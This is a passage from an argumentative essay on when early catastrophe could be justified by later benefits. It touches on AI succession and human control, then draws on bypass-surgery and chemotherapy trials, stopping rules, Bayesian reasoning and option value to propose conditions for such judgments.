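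The worry matters less to people who think welfare depends on more than experience. Barnett gives weight to preferences, and he is more confident that future AIs will have complex preferences than that they will be conscious. Someone who values knowledge for its own sake could also see some good in a civilisation of scientists who feel nothing. Someone who aims only to prevent suffering might even welcome it. But Faggella makes consciousness a condition of worthiness, so by his standard, if the AIs that replaced humanity turned out not to be conscious, they would have had no claim to replace it.

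### Refusing to give up control

Someone could also reject succession outright and hold that it would be better never to build superintelligence than to surrender human control. On this view, a better civilisation run by AIs would not justify the surrender, however conscious or happy the AIs were. If control turned out to be impossible, this view would also require people to give up the very long lives in Bostrom's model.

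The position does not specify which humans would be in control. If it were a few cruel people, as some of Bostrom's readers fear, most people alive could still be much worse off than they are now.

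## What evidence could justify accepting a period of catastrophe?

Bostrom compared launching a superintelligence to heart surgery, in which patients often accept a higher risk of dying now for a better chance of living longer. Surgeons can check whether the operation is worth that risk, because the benefit appears within a few years and they can compare patients who had the operation with similar patients who didn't.

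Researchers checked it for bypass surgery in the Surgical Treatment for Ischemic Heart Failure (STICH) trial. Between 2002 and 2007, doctors in 22 countries enrolled 1,212 people with blocked arteries and badly weakened hearts. Everyone was to take medicine, and an automated phone system randomly assigned about half to have a bypass operation as well, in which a surgeon uses blood vessels from elsewhere in the body to carry blood around the blockages.

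*Coronary-Artery Bypass Surgery in Patients with Left Ventricular Dysfunction* (Velazquez, Lee and colleagues, 2011) reported that about three times as many patients died within 30 days with surgery as without it. Total deaths stayed higher in the surgery group for more than two years. The survival curves then crossed, but after nearly five years the surgery group's advantage could still have been due to chance. Before seeing any results, the researchers had decided to follow the patients for five more years. *Coronary-Artery Bypass Surgery in Patients with Ischemic Cardiomyopathy* (Velazquez, Lee and colleagues, 2016) found that surgery clearly saved lives over this longer period.

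| Time since the random choice | Deaths, surgery and medicine | Deaths, medicine alone |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 22 of 610 (4%) | 7 of 602 (1%) |
| 56 months (median) | 218 (36%) | 244 (41%) |
| 9.8 years (median) | 359 (59%) | 398 (66%) |

Half of the surgery group lived for at least 7.7 years, compared with 6.3 years in the medicine group. The true benefit of surgery may be larger, since about a fifth of the medicine group eventually had the operation and 9% of the surgery group never had it.

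### What made the risk acceptable

Every patient in STICH gave written consent. The people who faced the danger also stood to gain, although those who died in the first month gained nothing. All the patients were already very ill, and about two in five of those in the medicine group died within roughly five years.

The comparison group mattered just as much. If every patient had had the operation, doctors would have seen 59% of them die within about ten years, and nobody could have known whether surgery had lengthened or shortened their lives.

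Each surgeon also had to submit records of bypass operations on at least 25 patients with weak hearts, no more than 5% of whom had died from the operation. An independent committee checked the trial's results as they came in and could call for it to stop.

Chinese peasants had none of these protections during the Great Leap Forward. Nobody asked for their consent, millions died before any benefit could reach them, and Mao dismissed the minister who warned him. Earlier experience also counted against the policy, because Soviet collectivization had led to famine.

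Ashby and Machin (1993) add in *Stopping rules, interim analyses and data monitoring committees* that doctors may assign treatments at random only while there is real uncertainty about which is better. The uncertainty has to exist among doctors as a group, so one doctor's strong hunch doesn't end it. By the same reasoning, a leader's certainty that hardship will bring later benefits doesn't settle the question while other informed people disagree.

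### Deciding when to stop

An interim analysis is a look at the results before a trial has finished. The STICH trial had ten. An independent committee usually conducts them, because doctors who see bad results may explain them away if they believe in the treatment, or may refuse to enrol anyone else.

Ashby and Machin describe a British trial that began without such a committee. In 1986 doctors started comparing neutron beams with ordinary radiotherapy for pelvic tumours. More than three years later, researchers analysed the deaths, mainly to check the quality of the data, and found that patients were doing much worse after neutron therapy. The organisers then set up a committee and suspended the trial.

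A stopping rule sets in advance what result would end a trial. It has to be strict, because each look at the data is another chance for a false alarm. Someone who looks ten times, and stops whenever a difference would pass the usual 5% test, has about a one-in-five chance of stopping a trial of two equally good treatments. One simple rule therefore allows stopping at an early look only if a difference that large would arise by chance in fewer than one in a thousand such trials.

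*Statistical analysis plan for the Alveolar Recruitment for Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome* (Damiani, Berwanger and colleagues, 2017) describes a rule for judging harm. The trial tested whether using high pressure to reopen collapsed parts of the lungs would help patients on ventilators. A committee reviewed the results after about a third and two-thirds of the expected deaths. It would have judged the method harmful if more patients were dying with it and a difference that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The organisers did not plan to stop early for good results, because trials that do so tend to exaggerate the benefit. They also lowered the pressure partway through, after three patients on the new method had cardiac arrests and needed resuscitation.

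The committee let the trial continue both times. When the trial ended, the investigators reported that 55% of patients on the new method had died within 28 days, compared with 49% of the other patients. A stopping rule can therefore limit a harm without detecting it early.

Judging a treatment is harder when doctors expect harm first and benefit later. A committee that had judged bypass surgery after six months would have concluded that it kills people. *Cautionary tales of survival analysis* advises committees to be very reluctant to stop a trial because of early differences, even clear ones. In one example, researchers in Cambridge ended a trial of two breast cancer operations because patients were doing better after the smaller one. A London team followed patients for ten years and found that, for cancers at the same stage, survival was better after the larger operation.

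A long period of early harm also makes a real benefit harder to detect. *The Impact of Design Misspecifications on Survival Outcomes in Cancer Clinical Trials* reports simulations of a treatment that raises the death rate by 20% at first and later cuts it by 40%. As the harmful period grew from three months to two years, standard tests detected the benefit less often.

None of this justifies waiting forever. In *Interim analyses and stopping rules in cancer clinical trials*, Whitehead (1993) advises choosing one clear target beforehand, such as survival after two years, when a toxic treatment has a delayed benefit. If nobody predicted a delayed benefit at the start, and patients on the new treatment are dying sooner, Whitehead thinks it "foolhardy or even callous" to continue because "something might turn up", an excuse people could use indefinitely.

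Anyone who defends a period of catastrophe should have to name a result that others can measure and a date by which to expect it. The slogan of the Great Leap Forward included a three-year deadline, but the death rate peaked in the third year.

### Why early harm proves nothing

Pain during a hard transition doesn't show that the plan is working, though people living through one are often told it does. A cancer treatment of the 1990s illustrates this. Doctors hoped to save women with high-risk breast cancer by giving them much larger doses of chemotherapy, a sensible idea because larger doses should kill more cancer cells. These doses also destroy the bone marrow, so doctors first collected some of each woman's stem cells and put them back afterwards.

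*High-Dose Chemotherapy Followed by Autologous Stem Cell Transplantation as a First-Line Therapy* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2012) combined 14 randomised trials covering 5,747 patients. Those assigned to high doses were about 3.4 times as likely to die from their treatment. They survived somewhat longer without the cancer returning, but not significantly longer overall. Wang and colleagues also cite another pooled analysis that found a modest improvement in survival. *High-dose chemotherapy and autologous bone marrow or stem cell transplantation versus conventional* (Farquhar, Marjoribanks and colleagues, 2016) concluded that survival improved little or not at all. *High dose chemotherapy and autologous bone marrow or stem cell transplantation* reports 15 deaths from the high-dose treatment and 2 from ordinary chemotherapy among women whose cancer had already spread, with no gain in five-year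 survival.

Bypass surgery roughly tripled deaths in the first month, and high-dose chemotherapy roughly tripled deaths from treatment. The later benefits outweighed the early harm for bypass surgery but mostly didn't for high-dose chemotherapy, and nobody could have predicted that difference from those deaths alone.

Bayes' rule explains why. It gives the odds that a plan will work after new evidence comes in:

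new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the plan works ÷ chance of the evidence if it fails).

Suppose a plan has a 5% chance of working, or odds of 1 to 19. (Where records of similar plans exist, the starting figure should come from them.) If hardship is 90% likely whether the plan works or fails, observing hardship leaves the chance at 5%, however severe the hardship is. If hardship is 60% likely under a working plan and 90% likely under a failing one, observing it multiplies the odds by 60/90, and the chance falls to about 3.4%.

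Early harm is evidence that a plan is working only if a working plan is more likely to cause it than a failing one. When Poland's government let loss-making factories close, that was some evidence of real reform, because a government only pretending to reform would have kept them open. A famine is not evidence that a plan is working, because bad plans are at least as likely as good ones to cause famines.

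Other evidence can greatly raise the chance that the plan is working. Suppose observers find three signs of success, each three times as likely if the plan is working as if it isn't. If the signs are independent, they multiply the odds by 27, from 1:19 to 27:19, which is a chance of about 59%. If all three come from one official's report, they may count as no more than a single sign, in which case the chance rises only to about 14%.

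Missing signs are also evidence. If each sign has a 60% chance of appearing under a working plan and a 20% chance under a failing one, its absence halves the odds that the plan is working. If all three fail to appear, a 5% chance that the plan is working drops to about 0.7%.

### Choosing the signs

A useful sign that early harms will pay off is one that a failing plan would rarely produce. For collective farming, it might be larger harvests on the first collective farms, weighed by people who didn't run them, or neighbouring peasants asking to join. For market reform, it might be new firms hiring people faster than old ones dismiss them. Steel output is a poor sign because a government can raise it by ordering people to make steel, whether or not the plan will ever improve people's lives.

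Someone has to name the signs that a plan is working before the results arrive. Otherwise, a planner could search 30 unrelated statistics for good news afterward. If each has a 20% chance of looking good even if the plan is failing, she has about a 96% chance of finding at least three that do.

A plan's advocate shouldn't choose the signs of progress alone, since she could pick things that will happen anyway, while her critics might pick things that no plan could achieve. The two sides could agree on a list beforehand and let someone else do the measuring. In the STICH trial, the experts who classified the causes of death didn't know which group each patient had been in. The people who would bear the harm should also help choose the signs, because villagers know whether they have food even when the national harvest figures look excellent.

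Supporters of a plan may make it difficult to compare the plan with any alternative. According to Testing Treatments' *Bone marrow transplantation*, researchers expected to take about three years to enrol roughly 1,000 women in two of the trials of high-dose chemotherapy, but it took seven. American hospitals were already selling the treatment outside trials, so women who could buy it had little reason to join a trial where chance decided whether they got it. One hospital company made $128 million in 1998, largely from cancer centres that offered the treatment.

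### The value of waiting

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published a classic argument for caution about irreversible choices in 1974. Suppose a society can preserve a wild area or permanently build on it. Preserving it keeps both options open, which is useful if people will later learn more about what the area is worth. In that case, building now needs a larger expected benefit than a simple comparison of costs and benefits would suggest, even if nobody minds taking risks.

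The same reasoning applies to a dead zone. Suppose a harm of 10 units gives a 15% chance of a gain of 100 units that could not come any other way. Acting now is worth 15 − 10 = 5 units, so the plan passes the break-even test. But suppose a study that costs 1 unit would reveal for certain whether the plan will work. In 15% of cases people would go ahead and come out 90 units better off, and in the other 85% they would avoid the harm. Studying the plan first is worth

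0.15 × 90 − 1 = 12.5 units.

If p is the chance of success and H is the harm, learning first is better whenever the losses from doing so are less than (1 − p) × H, the expected harm avoided, which is 8.5 units here. The formula doesn't include the size of the gain, so the promise of a larger future is no argument against waiting, as long as the opportunity will still be there afterwards.

If the opportunity might disappear, the size of the gain matters again. In the example, acting now is better if the chance of losing the opportunity during the study is more than about 56%. With a gain of 100,000 units, a chance of one in 2,000 is enough. People who would accept a catastrophe for the sake of a vast future can use this to argue for haste, but they need evidence that the opportunity will disappear and that the catastrophe won't destroy it sooner.

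Waiting for a study is also worse than going ahead without one if the losses from the study, including lives lost while it goes on, are too large, or if it teaches people nothing. A study that approves every plan lowers the value from 5 units to 4, because the study itself uses up 1 unit. An imperfect study can still be worthwhile. One that approves every good plan and a third of the bad ones would raise the value to about 9.7 units.

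Sometimes people can learn whether a plan will work only by starting it, but they can start in stages. If they find out after the first 2 units of harm, and stopping then prevents the other 8, the plan is worth 11.8 units. That is nearly as good as finding out beforehand, but only if someone is able to stop the plan.

### Testing a defence of catastrophe

A defender of a dead zone could try to meet five conditions:

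- People understand how the harm would lead to the benefit.
- The plan has worked on a small scale.
- No gentler route would lead to the same benefit.
- Its planners have fixed stopping points in advance.
- There will be survivors who are able to use them.

Understanding the mechanism is the weakest support for accepting early harm. High-dose chemotherapy had a believable mechanism, and so did an operation tested in the STICH trial, in which surgeons reshaped an enlarged heart to bring it closer to normal size. *Surgical Ventricular Restoration* describes earlier reports of better results when surgeons added this operation to a bypass, though most studies of it had not assigned patients at random. When the STICH researchers tested it on 1,000 patients, it made no difference to outcomes, according to *Perioperative changes in left ventricular systolic function following surgical revascularization*.

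In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper favored "piecemeal" social engineering, which reforms one institution at a time, over "utopian" social engineering, which rebuilds a whole society from a blueprint, because smaller changes are easier to correct. If a new system of health insurance works badly, people can see which change caused the problem and fix it, but nobody can tell which change did the damage when a government changes everything at once.

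Cornelissen argues in *Politics between philosophy and polemics* (2014) that Popper's distinction is hard to maintain if politics is only a kind of engineering. Engineers can find out which means will work, but citizens also have to reason about which ends are worth pursuing. Popper does need a better account of how to reason about ends, but a defender of a dead zone has already chosen the end, so Popper's advice about testing the means still applies.

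Small trials can mislead, however. One commune with a bad harvest can buy grain from its neighbours, but a whole country of communes can't. A model village may also have better managers and more money than later villages will get. And some plans can't be tried on a small scale. No small trial could have tested Mao's expectation that nuclear war would lead to world socialism.

It is hard to prove that no gentler route exists, because people may not have thought of one. Someone defending a harmful transition can at least try the obvious alternatives first. STICH compared surgery with good medical treatment, whereas Stalin abandoned the NEP without finding out how well it would have done in the 1930s.

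Stopping points matter because a half-finished plan can pass the break-even test simply because less harm remains, without any new evidence that it is working. A stopping point makes people check whether the promised signs of success have appeared, as well as how much harm is left. It is useless if everyone who might stop the plan is dead, in prison or afraid to speak.

| Condition | Famine or revolution | Death of everyone |
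|---|---|---|
| Known mechanism | Possible | Possible only in theory |
| Success at small scale | Sometimes possible | Impossible |
| No gentler route | Hard to show | Hard to show |
| Stopping points | Possible | Useful only beforehand |
| Survivors able to stop | Possible | Impossible |

Killing part of humanity wouldn't show what would follow extinction, because the survivors would influence everything that came afterwards. If humanity went extinct, no human could check whether the promised future had arrived or change course if it hadn't. A successor might monitor its own progress, but it would be judging itself, and it couldn't bring anyone back.

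An act that only risks extinction is different, because people survive if it goes well. People can prepare for it in stages and stop at any stage before the dangerous one. Once they take the dangerous step, it is too late to act on what they learn.

A plan that met all five conditions could still wrong its victims. Similarly, doctors are not allowed to operate on a patient who refuses, even if they have excellent evidence for the operation.

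### When refusing is also dangerous

The obvious objection to these conditions is that refusing every unprecedented risk may also lead to catastrophe. Louis Washkansky, who received the first human heart transplant in 1967, died 18 days later, but the operation has since given many people years of life. Surgeons could never have learned that it worked in humans if they had required proof of that before the first operation.

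Washkansky's operation met more of the conditions than it might seem, because surgeons had practised on animals for years, and he was dying and had agreed to it. But an entire society could face a new threat with no time for trials.

Suppose a new disease will cause a loss of 40 units if governments do nothing. Giving everyone an untested vaccine would cause a loss of 10 units and have a 50% chance of preventing the loss of 40. The expected loss from acting now is 10 + 20 = 30 units, which is terrible but better than 40. A study could settle whether the vaccine works, but the disease would cause an extra loss of 12 units during the study. If the vaccine worked, people would use it and lose 10 units; otherwise, they would leave it alone and lose 40. The expected loss from waiting is therefore 12 + 25 = 37 units, so they should use the vaccine now.

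In this case, normal life is not one of the options. The vaccine mostly endangers the same people it might save, unlike the first generation in History B, who suffer for the benefit of strangers. A government could still meet some of the conditions by letting people refuse the vaccine, starting with volunteers, publishing the number of deaths every day, and stopping if the vaccine killed more people than expected.

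Leaders who want to impose a hardship have a strong motive to claim that every alternative is terrible, as Stalin did in 1931. That claim needs its own evidence, preferably from people who gain nothing if others believe it. Such evidence is available for an asteroid, whose path astronomers in rival countries can check, but rarely for a government's account of its enemies' secret plans.

Even a real threat justifies only the harm that helps to remove it. A government that must choose between a dangerous vaccine and a deadlier disease may have to accept many deaths on weak evidence. It would accept them because of the lives it expected to save, and would not need to believe that a better civilisation would follow.
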